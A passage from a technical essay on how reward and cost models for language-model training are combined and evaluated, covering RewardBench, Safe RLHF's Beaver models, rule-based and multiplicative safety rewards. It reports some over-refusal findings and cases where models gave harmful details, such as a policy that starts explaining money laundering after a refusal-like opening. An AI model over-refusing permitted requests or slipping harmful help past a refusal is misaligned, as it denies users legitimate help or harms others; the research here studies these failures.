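| Correctness | 3.5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 4.0 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 3.0 | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0 |
| **Combined score** | | **4.81** | **5.90** | **6.55** |

The negative weight on verbosity penalizes long replies. If cutting the reply lowered its verbosity from 3 to 1 and changed nothing else, the 70B model's recommended score would rise from 5.90 to 6.70. The score for policy training would stay at 6.55, because it doesn't depend on length.

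In an appendix on evaluation, Wang, Dong and colleagues write that the weights behind their RewardBench results came from "a search for optimal weights". They don't say which values they tried or which data they used to compare them. For policy training they chose the three-attribute sum because it best separated the chosen from the rejected replies on RewardBench prompts. It is unclear how both sums can be the best, but perhaps one ranks more pairs correctly and the other leaves a wider gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies.

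Choosing weights on a benchmark and then reporting the result on the same benchmark is an evaluation problem. Another problem is that the 70B model scored 88.8% on RewardBench with the five-attribute sum, but the policies learned from the three-attribute sum.

The weights also don't reliably show how much each attribute matters. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94 in the annotators' ratings, so a developer could move weight from one to the other with little effect on the ranking of replies. This may be why the 340B model's weight on helpfulness is less than half the 70B model's.

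None of the five heads is for safety, although the annotators also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The 70B model still scored 92.8% in RewardBench's safety category, which mostly tests whether a model prefers refusals to harmful answers. The researchers suggest that helpful replies in their data also tended to be safe. The annotation guidelines may have contributed, because they describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating. NVIDIA's helpfulness head therefore differs from Safe RLHF's reward model, whose annotators had to ignore harm.

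NVIDIA later found that it could drop the other four heads. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly above the five-attribute model's 92.4%, and it needs no weights to combine attribute scores. The researchers then trained it further on preference pairs, with more emphasis on pairs where annotators had a strong preference. This raised its score to 93.7%, compared with 92.7% for the same training without the helpfulness model as a starting point.

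### Training a ranking head and attribute heads together

Those researchers trained on ratings first and preferences afterwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both at once. Their model, SMORM, has a ranking head and several attribute heads on top of the same language model:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss of the ranking head + squared error of the attribute heads

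The preference pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets, which is useful because preference pairs are plentiful but ratings for several attributes are expensive to collect.

A developer can take the final score from the ranking head, from the plain average of the attribute heads, or from the average of both. Suppose the ranking head scores the reply about cleaning products 1.2 and the attribute heads give the ratings in the table above. The attribute average is 2.9, and averaging that with the ranking score gives 2.05. Cutting the reply's verbosity from 3 to 1 would lower the attribute average to 2.5, because a plain average of these five attributes rewards verbosity, which NVIDIA's recommended weights penalize.

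Joint training helped the attribute heads most. With a seven-billion-parameter model and 40,000 preference pairs, their average scored 79.9 on RewardBench, up from 66.0 when they were trained alone. In a two-billion-parameter model, the ranking head improved from 64.2 to 71.0.

Nearly all of the attribute heads' gain came from two of RewardBench's four categories, ordinary chat (71.8 to 94.4) and safety (54.3 to 83.6). The ratings came from HelpSteer2, which has no safety attribute. The safety gain must therefore have come from the preference pairs, which changed the part of the model that all the heads share. The results show that the average became a better measure of overall preference, but they don't show whether the correctness head became better at measuring correctness.

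Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the attribute average can't fall far below the ranking score:

attribute average ≥ c × ranking score − ε

where c and ε are constants. A higher ranking score raises the minimum for a reply's attribute average. The average itself can still be lower than that of a reply with a worse ranking score, especially if ε is large.

The researchers compared SMORM with a ranking model and an attribute model that were trained separately and then averaged. In a Best-of-N test on unfamiliar prompts, this pair selected worse replies than an ordinary ranking model alone. The researchers attribute this to the weak attribute model, which made the averaged score worse. The replies SMORM selected kept improving as N grew. A larger reward model judged the replies in these tests, as in the overoptimization experiments of Gao and colleagues, so the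 results do not measure human preferences.

The paper also says that a 7B model can outperform a 70B one. The 7B version with a gate like ArmoRM's scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 88.8 for NVIDIA's 70B model. The margin is tiny, and the smaller model was trained on 40,000 preference pairs in addition to NVIDIA's ratings.

A more recent design moves the heads into the policy. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave a language model one output head for each goal and trained each head on its own preference pairs. When the model writes a reply, it combines the heads' predictions for the next word using weights that the user can change. These weights set the trade-off during generation instead of in the reward, so the developer doesn't need to train a new policy for each set of weights.

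### Adding rules to a helpful-only score

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately started from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, with no unsafe requests in the data. On prompts that called for a refusal, its scores did not separate good refusals from bad ones or from forbidden answers. They used a set of rules to make these distinctions.

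The researchers broke their safety policy down into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The combined score is

combined score = helpful-only score + sum of (weight × probability)

The weights come from a separate fitting step. The researchers generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one and some with known faults, and ranked them by the rules. They then adjusted the weights, with the reward model fixed, to reduce this loss for each pair:

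loss = max(0, 1 + worse reply's combined score − better reply's combined score)

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Each type of prompt has only about 20 weights, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

These rules matter most when the policy should refuse, so the reply about cleaning products doesn't help here. This invented example instead uses a request for a threatening letter and three possible replies. The weights are +1.5 for refusing, −1.4 for lecturing the user and −2.0 for complying, and the grader is certain about every statement.

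| Reply | Helpful-only score | Points from the rules | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 1.0 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | +1.5 − 1.4 | 1.3 |
| The letter | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The combined score ranks the three replies correctly, although the helpful-only model reverses their order. A benchmark that tested the helpful-only model on such prompts would record three errors, none of which would affect the policy.

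The weights suit only the reward model they were fitted to. If a new version ranked all replies in the same order but gave scores four times as large, the letter would have a combined score of 6.0 and the polite refusal 5.5. The developer would have to refit the weights, even though the model's pairwise accuracy would be unchanged.

The grader's quality matters too. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Policies trained with different graders were about equally safe, but those trained with smaller graders over-refused more.

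The researchers then compared three policies on 353 prompts, with members of the team as judges. The policy trained with the rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of the harmless requests. A policy trained on human safety labels was never unsafe but answered only 84.7% of the harmless requests. The helpful-only policy avoided unsafe content 93.6% of the time and answered 98.1% of the harmless requests. The rules made a bigger difference on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they raised the share of safe replies from 69% to 96% by an automated measure.

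### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI method, used for GPT-5, that evaluates the model's reply instead of the user's request. Earlier models learned to classify a request as acceptable or not, then comply or refuse. This worked badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. One of those models, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound when the question sounded neutral, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

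Two reward models score each reply to a safety-related prompt from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

combined score = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for a reply that fully follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor or borderline ones. A reply can get a high helpfulness score either by doing what the user asked or by declining, explaining why, and offering useful alternatives.

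Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the reply about cleaning products a score of 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). A version without the details about gases might score 0.70 (0.7 × 1), and a bare refusal would score 0.10 (0.1 × 1). If the two scores were added instead, the original reply and the bare refusal would tie at 1.1.

Multiplying the scores works only if the safety model gives seriously harmful replies a 0. If it gave one 0.2 instead, a helpfulness score of 0.9 would bring the combined score to 0.18, more than the bare refusal gets. Sums and products are sensitive to different errors. For replies to one prompt, adding the same amount to every safety score leaves the ranking under a sum unchanged but can alter it under a product. Doubling every safety score can alter the ranking under a sum but not under a product. A test of the safety model's pairwise accuracy would not detect either change.

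Unlike the helpfulness model in Rule Based Rewards, the one here must recognize a good refusal. It would score lower for doing so on a test set that always labels the fullest answer as the most helpful.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. On prompts that could serve harmless or harmful ends, the version trained with the new method gave safer replies than the one trained to refuse. On clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe. The new method also changed the example replies used to train the model before reinforcement learning, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but can't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

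### What each rule requires of its components

| Design | Components | Rule of combination | What each component must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Helpfulness model, safety model, risk tags on prompts | Safety score if the prompt has a tag or the score is below 0.15, otherwise helpfulness score | The tags must cover risky prompts. The safety model must rank replies to them and put unsafe replies to other prompts below 0.15. The helpfulness model must rank the remaining replies. |
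| DeepSeek-R1 | Helpfulness model, safety model, two sets of prompts | The score from the model for the prompt's set | Each prompt must be in the right set, and each model must be reliable on its own set. |
| ArmoRM | 19 attribute heads, gate | Weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prompt | The heads must stay on the scale that the gate learned from. The gate must tell from the prompt which attributes matter. |
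| HelpSteer2 and Nemotron-4 340B | Five attribute heads | Weighted sum with fixed weights | The heads must predict ratings on a scale that suits the weights and means the same for every prompt. |
| SMORM | Ranking head, attribute heads | Ranking head, average of the attribute heads, or average of both | The ranking head must order replies correctly. For an average, the heads must also have compatible scales, and a higher rating must mean a better reply. |
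| Rule Based Rewards | Helpful-only reward model, grader | Helpful-only score plus weighted rule scores | The reward model must rank acceptable replies and keep the scale it had when the weights were fitted. The grader must judge each statement correctly. |
| Safe-completions | Helpfulness model, safety model | Product of the two scores | The safety model must give severe violations a score close to 0. The helpfulness model must give credit for useful refusals and little for bare ones. |

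## The view that all models should take one general test

Each of these designs requires something different from its components, so one test may not suit them all. Some researchers still want every reward model and cost model to take the same broad test, whatever pipeline it came from.

The best argument for a common test is that people use published models apart from the systems they were built for. The Peking University team behind Safe RLHF released its reward model and cost model as separate downloads under the name Beaver. The download page, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, presents the cost model as part of Safe RLHF, but anyone can use it for something else. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user of the RewardBench benchmark who ran the cost model alone on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled for general quality. A developer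 who adopts only one of the two models needs to know how it behaves without the other, which results from the original pipeline don't show.

A shared test also makes it possible to compare models on a scale that no developer could match with a private test. Before RewardBench, developers mostly reported how often their reward models agreed with older preference datasets, and popular newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no public test set. Lambert and colleagues ran 75 models, including ordinary reward models and chat models with implicit rewards, through the same pairs with the same code. The successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2026), again covers many skills, and Stanford AIMS Lab's page for it lists results for 188 models and other test subjects.

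Separate scores for each skill can also show where a model is weak. Two versions of the chat model Zephyr, which differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, scored 74.3 and 61.0 on RewardBench's safety section. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from that data. In the same section, the chat model Qwen1.5-14B ranked refusals above dangerous answers in 93% of pairs but ranked helpful answers above needless refusals in only 41.6%, a tendency to over-refuse that the first figure alone would not show.

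### How RewardBench builds and scores its pairs

RewardBench has four sections of its own, with nearly 3,000 pairs in total, and a fifth made up of older test sets.

| Section | Pairs | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger chat model, or with a high rating | From a weaker model, or with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Slightly worse, or a good-looking answer to a different instruction |
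| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming | Gives harmful content, or refuses needlessly |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code, or a reference solution to a maths problem | Code with a bug, or a model's solution with an error |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | The preferred reply in an older dataset | The other reply |

The test was designed to keep models from scoring well through simple shortcuts. In one Chat subset, the better replies average 1,790 characters and the worse ones 1,774, so preferring longer replies helps little. Chat Hard includes 134 "neighbor" pairs, in which the worse reply may be fluent and detailed but answers a closely related instruction instead of the user's.

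For the two main refusal subsets, GPT-3.5 supplied the refusals and a chat model without safety training supplied the harmful answers. Another 250 pairs come from XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. In these pairs, the helpful answer is the better reply.

People checked the pairs, following written instructions. They could not accept a refusal as the better reply in a test of capabilities, but were to expect refusals as the better replies in tests of safety. This is sensible for a model that must express an overall preference. It also means the labels already weigh help against harm, which Safe RLHF does only when it combines its two models.

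Within most sections, every pair counts equally. AI2's *RewardBench*, the code repository that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) maintains for the benchmark, makes an exception in Reasoning and gives the 447 maths pairs as much total weight as the 984 code pairs. Prior Sets is a plain average of four datasets, whatever their size, and counts half as much as the other sections:

overall score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

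### The Beaver models' results

Lambert and colleagues tested version 1.0 of both Beaver models.

| | Reward model | Cost model | Random scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.8 | 61.7 | 50.0 |
| Chat Hard | 28.7 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Safety | 29.4 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| Reasoning | 34.6 | 54.8 | 50.0 |
| Prior Sets | 59.9 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| **Overall** | **45.4** | **59.8** | **50.0** |

The reward model's overall score is (81.8 + 28.7 + 29.4 + 34.6 + 29.95) / 4.5, or 45.4, which is the lowest in the paper's full results and below the score for random scoring. The cost model's overall score is (61.7 + 42.3 + 81.8 + 54.8 + 28.5) / 4.5, or 59.8. A developer who chose between them by overall score would pick the cost model, even for a project that needed helpful replies.

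The subsets of Safety make the reward model's low score easier to understand.

| Safety subset | Pairs | Better reply | Reward model | Cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | 3.0 | 99.0 |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | 28.0 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, harmful requests | 154 | Refusal | 15.6 | 99.4 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 250 | Helpful answer | 78.8 | 35.2 |
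| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless reply | 19.1 | 76.5 |

Since the Beaver reward model was trained only on helpfulness rankings, it should prefer a full answer to a refusal. It did so in 97 of the 100 pairs with dangerous requests, and RewardBench counted all 97 as errors. Preferring the refusals would have raised its benchmark score but made it a worse measure of helpfulness.

A result from the older datasets also fits this explanation. The reward model agreed with the labels in 38.0% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and the cost model agreed in 67.8%. Lambert and colleagues report these results but leave them out of the overall score.

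The cost model's 35.2% pairwise accuracy on harmless requests is also hard to interpret. If a user asks how to stop a computer program, neither an explanation nor a refusal does any harm, so there is no strong reason for a cost model to rank one above the other. The reward model is supposed to favour the explanation. It would be a real fault if the cost model gave a harmless explanation a cost above zero, but pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether that happened.

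### How much the division of labour explains

In an appendix passage titled "Safety In or After RLHF", Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that RewardBench may be unfair to models that developers intend to use with additional safety classifiers. They say each classifier should be tested on "the sections it controls". They were thinking mainly of small models that block a chat system's unsafe output. Beaver's cost model is used during training instead, but the same reasoning applies because the cost model also handles a task that the reward model was never meant to do.

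The paper does not report a score for the two Beaver models together, but a rough one is easy to calculate from its results. With Safety taken from the cost model and everything else from the reward model, the overall score is

(81.8 + 28.7 + 81.8 + 34.6 + 29.95) / 4.5 = 57.1

This score is 11.7 points higher than the reward model's alone and above chance, but still poor. It is also lower than the cost model's 59.8, because the cost model did better on Chat Hard and Reasoning. The cost model scored only 42.3 and 54.8 on those, but a model that is close to guessing can still beat one that consistently prefers the wrong reply.

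The calculation uses published Safety averages that contain a mistake. They match a version of the leaderboard's code that swapped the weights of the two XSTest subsets, giving 250 to the harmful requests and 154 to the harmless ones. This helped models that favour refusals. Nathan Lambert's account, natolambert, later corrected the weights in *Update src/constants.py* and noted that the error had lasted until 9 September 2024. With the right weights, the reward model's Safety score rises from 29.4 to about 37.6 and the cost model's falls from 81.8 to about 73.5. The reward model's overall score becomes 47.3, which would still be last, the cost model's becomes 58.0, and the pair's drops from 57.1 to 55.2.

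Using the cost model for all of Safety is also too crude, because the reward model is the one meant to prefer a useful answer to a needless refusal. If the reward model is used for the harmless XSTest requests and the cost model for the other four subsets, Safety rises to about 88.3 and the overall score to 58.5. The fact that the two models were built for different tasks can therefore explain nearly all of the weakness in Safety.

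A preference for answers over refusals can't explain the rest of the Beaver reward model's low score. A model that always preferred the answer to the refusal but made no mistakes in the other sections would get only the harmless requests right in Safety. It would score about 34 there and about 85 overall. Beaver's reward model scores far lower. Without Safety, its average over the remaining sections is 50.0, the same as random scoring. The same calculation gives 63.7 for Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward, which also has seven billion parameters, so model size is probably not the whole explanation.

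The Chat Hard result is the more worrying of the two. On the "neighbor" pairs, the reward model chose the reply that followed the user's instruction only 10.4% of the time. These pairs are difficult, and GPT-3.5 scored only 14.9% as a judge. But a reply that answers the wrong question isn't helpful, and the cost model isn't meant to penalize such a reply if it is harmless, so a pipeline that combined the two models would still reward it.

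The reward model's Reasoning average of 34.6 combines about 60% on the code pairs with only 8.7% on the maths pairs. A score so far below chance means that the model's ratings track some difference between the correct and incorrect maths solutions. That difference may be style. The correct solutions are reference answers, while the incorrect ones come from a version of GPT-4, and a reward model that learned to rate fuller explanations more highly may favour the GPT-4 solutions. At least two other older reward models also scored below 11% on these pairs.

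The extra weight on maths makes the problem look larger. If every Reasoning pair counted equally, the reward model would score about 44 instead of 34.6, which is still below chance. A developer would have good reason not to use it to score maths solutions. How much this matters for Safe RLHF depends on whether the policy's training prompts include maths, which a test matched to the component's own task would take into account.

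The general test therefore works reasonably well as a warning to developers who want to use the Beaver reward model alone. They should know that it scores harmful answers above refusals, even though its creators intended this. But the overall score is a poor guide to whether the model is a good component, because it combines that intended behaviour with real faults.

### The sign of a cost score

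A cost model can also fail a general test because its scores have the opposite sign. RewardBench gives a model credit when the better reply has the higher score, but a higher cost means more harm. Evaluators have to multiply costs by −1 before reading them as preferences.

Suppose a cost model correctly gives a harmful answer a higher cost (6) than a refusal (−8). If the benchmark's software uses these costs as scores, the harmful answer scores higher and the software counts the pair as wrong. If the software negates the costs first, the scores are −6 and 8, and it counts the pair as right. Failing to negate turns an accuracy of 99% into 1%, so a very good cost model can get a very low result.

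The example on the cost model's download page confirms that negative scores indicate harmless responses. When a user says hello and the assistant offers to help, the model returns −10.75.

Beaver's cost model scored between 99% and 100% on three subsets in which the better reply is a refusal, so Lambert and colleagues must have negated the costs for the published results. If they had not, its overall score would have been 40.2 instead of 59.8, ignoring ties, and it would have ranked last instead of the reward model.

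The correction may have been added later. AI2's list of software versions has the entry "fix beaver cost model" immediately after the release version, with no explanation of the fix. A missing minus sign is an obvious possibility, but an error in loading the model or formatting its input would fit the entry equally well.

### The cost model on UltraFeedback

The user who ran the cost model on UltraFeedback also noticed that the model's agreement with the dataset's labels was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0%, depending on how many examples the software processed at a time. This setting shouldn't affect a model's judgments.

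Interconnects reports that an investigation found the user had not used the cost model's conversation format. With the right format and two small changes to how the software prepared the text, agreement on the 985 test pairs was between 45.2% and 46.1%. The remaining variation came from small numerical differences in how the models run, and Interconnects suggests expecting an error of one to three percentage points in most results of this kind.

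What 46% means depends on the sign.

| | If the software negated the costs | If it used the raw costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the cost model rated the preferred reply as less harmful | 46% | 54% |
| Average cost of the preferred replies | −3.61 | +3.61 |
| Average cost of the other replies | −3.77 | +3.77 |

Negation is more likely because the leaderboard results required it and because most of UltraFeedback consists of ordinary requests, for which costs should be below zero. However, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model marked hundreds of safe replies as unsafe, which weakens the second reason, since even harmless text can have a positive raw cost.

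In either case, the result is close to 50%, which is what a working cost model should produce on such data. UltraFeedback's labels reflect general quality, and when both replies are harmless, any difference in harm has little to do with which one is better. If the costs were negated, the model scored the preferred replies as very slightly more harmful, perhaps because fuller answers contain more that could be objectionable. A strong reward model in the same investigation matched 76% to 78% of the labels. The 30-point gap shows that a cost model is a bad substitute for a general reward model, but it does not measure how well the cost model detects harm.

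The test also gives unstable results for this model because the two groups of replies have similar scores. Their averages differ by 0.16, while individual scores typically vary by about 3.5. When two replies have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order. Interconnects suggests that better reward models should have wider margins and be less sensitive to such noise, but a cost model can have narrow margins because the replies do not differ in harm.

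RewardBench's own pairs show a similar contrast. AI2's repository includes results for Beaver's cost model that don't reproduce the paper's averages, so they must come from a different run. On the three subsets with nearly perfect scores, the two runs are within two points of each other. On the maths pairs, the cost model scored 46.5% in the paper and 29.5% in the repository, which lowers its Reasoning score from 54.8 to 46.7.

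## The view that each model should be tested on its own task

On this view, each component should be tested on the kind of label it was trained on. A reward model should predict which reply people found more helpful, a cost model which reply they found more harmful, and a correctness head how people rated correctness. On a general benchmark, a cost model loses points for failing to rank two harmless replies by quality, although it wasn't trained to do that.

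If a reward model does badly on new helpfulness comparisons, the developer knows which model to retrain and which data to inspect. Meta argues in *Llama 2* that there is no settled way to evaluate a whole chat model, but ranking two replies is a well-defined task, so a better reward model should, other things being equal, lead directly to a better policy. That link between reward model and policy needs separate evidence, but a reward model that can't predict the kind of label it was trained on is unlikely to help train a policy much.

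### Safe RLHF's own tests

Dai and colleagues tested the reward and cost models from all three rounds on held-out data from their own project.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: ranking by helpfulness | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model: ranking by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model: safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

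The researchers trained the unified models on equal amounts of data from each round. They used these models to compare policies from different rounds, but never to train a policy.

The first-round reward model ranked 78% of these pairs correctly but scored below chance on RewardBench. Both results can be true because the two tests use very different pairs. Most first-round prompts came from public datasets about safety, so the matched test gives little evidence about maths or following unusual instructions, and RewardBench exposed real faults in both.

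Whether 78% is good depends on how consistent the labels are. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons. If a share p of people favours the more popular reply in every pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.69 when p is about 0.81. A model that always chose the more popular reply would then match 81% of labels, if each label came from one person. The same calculation for harm, where agreement was 66.53%, gives about 79%. By this rough estimate, the reward models and the cost models of the three rounds were three to five points below the best possible result. The best possible result may be higher than estimated, because the project removed invalid pairs and checked the labels, or lower, because some pairs divide people more than others.

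The unified models did worse at ranking than the models from any single round. They had to cover replies from several policies, which may be harder than covering replies from one.

Safety classification accuracy fell from 95.62% to 84.54% when the researchers began adding prompts that had defeated the previous policy. Replies to such prompts are probably harder to classify, so the drop doesn't show that the second cost model was worse than the first.

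### Why a cost model needs two tests

Safe RLHF needs the cost model's rankings to steer the policy and its safe/unsafe predictions to adjust λ. A cost model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, as in this invented example with four replies to the same dangerous request.

| Reply | Correct label | Cost from model A | Cost from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | Unsafe | 7 | 1 |
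| A vague but usable hint | Unsafe | 5 | 2 |
| A refusal that insults the user | Safe | 3 | −2 |
| A polite refusal | Safe | 1 | −1 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **6 of 6** | **4 of 6** |
| **Replies classified correctly** | | **2 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

Model A ranks every pair correctly but gives both refusals a positive cost. In training, λ would keep rising even if the policy refused every time. Model B puts each reply on the correct side of zero, but a policy could lower its cost by replacing the hint with full instructions.

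Model A would therefore pass if only ranking were tested, and model B if only classification were. Ranking accuracy also isn't comparable with classification accuracy, because it includes pairs in which both replies are safe or both are unsafe, and these are often close calls. That may be why the unified cost model scored lower on ranking (70.44%) than on classification (85.83%).

### Testing each model on the other's task

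A developer who wants two separate scorers can also check that they are separate by testing each one on the other's labels. When Bai and colleagues ran such cross-tests, models trained on only one kind of label scored far below chance on the other.

To see why such a result can be a success, let a be a helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness labels, and let q be the share of test pairs in which the more helpful reply is also the more harmful one. If the model makes errors equally often in both kinds of pair, then

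accuracy on harmlessness labels = a × (1 − q) + (1 − a) × q

| Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness if 20% of pairs conflict | Accuracy on harmlessness if 80% of pairs conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% | 26% |

When most pairs conflict, a better helpfulness model gets a lower harmlessness score, while a model that guesses stays at 50%. A score of 26% is therefore evidence of separation.

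This reading only works if the two sets of labels conflict. Beaver's reward model also scored far below chance on RewardBench's maths pairs, but a correct solution is no more harmful than an incorrect one, so that low score indicates a fault. The model also has to pass the test on its own labels, since a developer could learn nothing about separation from a reward model that ranked helpfulness at random.

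Meta's two reward models show a much weaker separation. These are their accuracies in *Llama 2*:

| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness comparisons | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta's safety comparisons | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| OpenAI's comparisons of summaries | 75.5% | 71.7% |

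Neither model falls below chance on any of these sets. Meta trained each model partly on the other's kind of data, so it did not aim for the complete separation of Safe RLHF. SteamSHP-XL, a public model that Meta tested for comparison, looks more like a pure helpfulness scorer. It matched 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels but only 34.2% of its harmlessness labels.

On Meta's safety test, the safety model beat the helpfulness model by only 1.7 points on average, but that average includes many pairs of replies that annotators could hardly tell apart. Where annotators called one reply "significantly better", the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%. Where they called the difference negligible or were unsure, both scored about 55%. On the helpfulness test, the gap between the models was 7.0 points overall and 16.1 points for the clearest pairs. A matched test should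 therefore report results by strength of preference, because a change in the number of near-ties can move the average even if the model stays the same.

### What a matched test of a cost model should contain

An ordinary held-out set may not be enough to test a cost model. Pandit and colleagues ran Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 replies from Safe RLHF's own test data. It correctly classified all 534 unsafe replies but only 44 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 84.54% and 95.62%. A new classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on Safe RLHF's training data correctly classified 97.0% of the same replies.

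The gap is far too large to be chance. Pandit and colleagues attribute it to oversensitivity to alarming words, but they were testing a rival's model, and a mistake in running it could also explain the gap. Their example scores for the model lie between 0 and 1, whereas its download page lists a raw cost of −10.75 for a harmless greeting. They may have converted the scores, and an error in the conversion or in the conversation format could have moved most safe replies across the threshold.

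Ranking results would help settle the question, because a model that labels 956 of 1,000 replies unsafe may still rank them sensibly. On RewardBench, Beaver's cost model ranked refusals above harmful answers almost without error. If a different threshold separated the safe replies from the unsafe ones, the problem would be the threshold; otherwise, the explanation about alarming words would be more convincing.

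A cost model is most likely to get the sign wrong on borderline harm, so a test made up of flagrant cases will overstate its accuracy. For Safe RLHF-V, which extends the method to images, Ji and colleagues graded unsafe replies as minor, moderate or severe. They also trained a filter for unsafe content on the same data. It wrongly flagged 47% of harmless content when trained with plain safe/unsafe labels and 20% when trained with graded labels. This result is about training, but a tester could use the same grades to see whether a cost model's errors are confined to minor cases.

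The choice of pairs can also make a model look better than it is. Ji and colleagues picked one reply at random from the outputs of several models and paired it with the reply least similar to it. Two replies from the same policy are usually more alike, and probably harder to rank.

To test how each judge responds to alarming words, Pandit and colleagues used the XSTest prompts, some of which only sound dangerous. They had a Safe RLHF policy answer all 450 prompts, then counted how many replies each judge assessed correctly.

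| Judge | Harmless prompts (250) | Harmful prompts (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 18 | 14 |
| New classifier | 225 | 187 |
| Human experts | 221 | 179 |

The new classifier has higher counts than the human experts, which seems odd for a test of agreement with human judgment. A reply probably counted as correct whenever the judge marked it safe. If so, the classifier passed at least 12 replies that the experts did not, and a cost model that marked everything safe would get a perfect score. A better test would mix harmless replies that contain alarming words with harmful replies in calm, technical language.

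A cost model should also be tested on whether it can tell one refusal from another, which is harder than the usual test of telling a refusal from a harmful answer. Bai and colleagues concluded that a model can learn what to avoid from their harmlessness data, in which workers had marked the more harmful reply, but not what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. Ji and colleagues rated safety from −3 to +3, giving 0 or 1 to a bare refusal and 2 or 3 to one that also warns and advises the user. They found that existing models rarely wrote short refusals, so they added some from another model, at a rate of 4%, to make such replies familiar.

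Some replies only look like refusals. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a Safe RLHF policy calls money laundering illegal, advises against it, and then begins to explain how to do it. A cost model that scores replies mainly by the tone of their opening would miss the harm.

Long replies raise the same problem, because one harmful sentence can be surrounded by several harmless paragraphs. They also contain more words that might set off a false alarm. A tester can check for both errors by editing replies. Adding harmless text to a safe reply should leave its cost roughly unchanged, and adding a harmful sentence should raise the cost whether the sentence comes first or last.

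Replies from newer policies matter in testing because the cost model will have to score such replies during training. Bai and colleagues tested their final preference model on helpfulness data from three stages of the project. Its accuracy was 74% on replies from the earliest models, 70% on replies that an earlier preference model had selected, and 67% on replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good replies apart. The same check isn't possible with their harmlessness data, because 42,000 of the 44,000 comparisons came from the earliest models and none came from the latest.

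A matched test also has to use the labelling rule that the cost model was trained on. Pandit and colleagues label a reply unsafe if it contains anything that could help a malicious user, whatever the user's purpose. Under this rule, suggestions for how characters in a dystopian novel might smuggle information past surveillance count as unsafe. Another project could reasonably label them safe, and a cost model trained on that project's labels would lose points on a test that used Pandit and colleagues' rule, even if it had learned its own rule correctly.

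Finally, the test needs enough examples from each of these groups. The new classifier scored 98% on a separate set of jailbreak examples, but that set had only 48 replies, of which it misclassified one. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% could easily get the same score.

### What the heads of a reward model measure

A head gets its name from the ratings it learned to predict, but it may predict new ratings well without measuring the quality in its name. For example, annotators' ratings of helpfulness and correctness in NVIDIA's data had a correlation of 0.94. A head that predicted the helpfulness ratings perfectly and ignored correctness would still account for 88% of the variance in the correctness ratings (0.94²).

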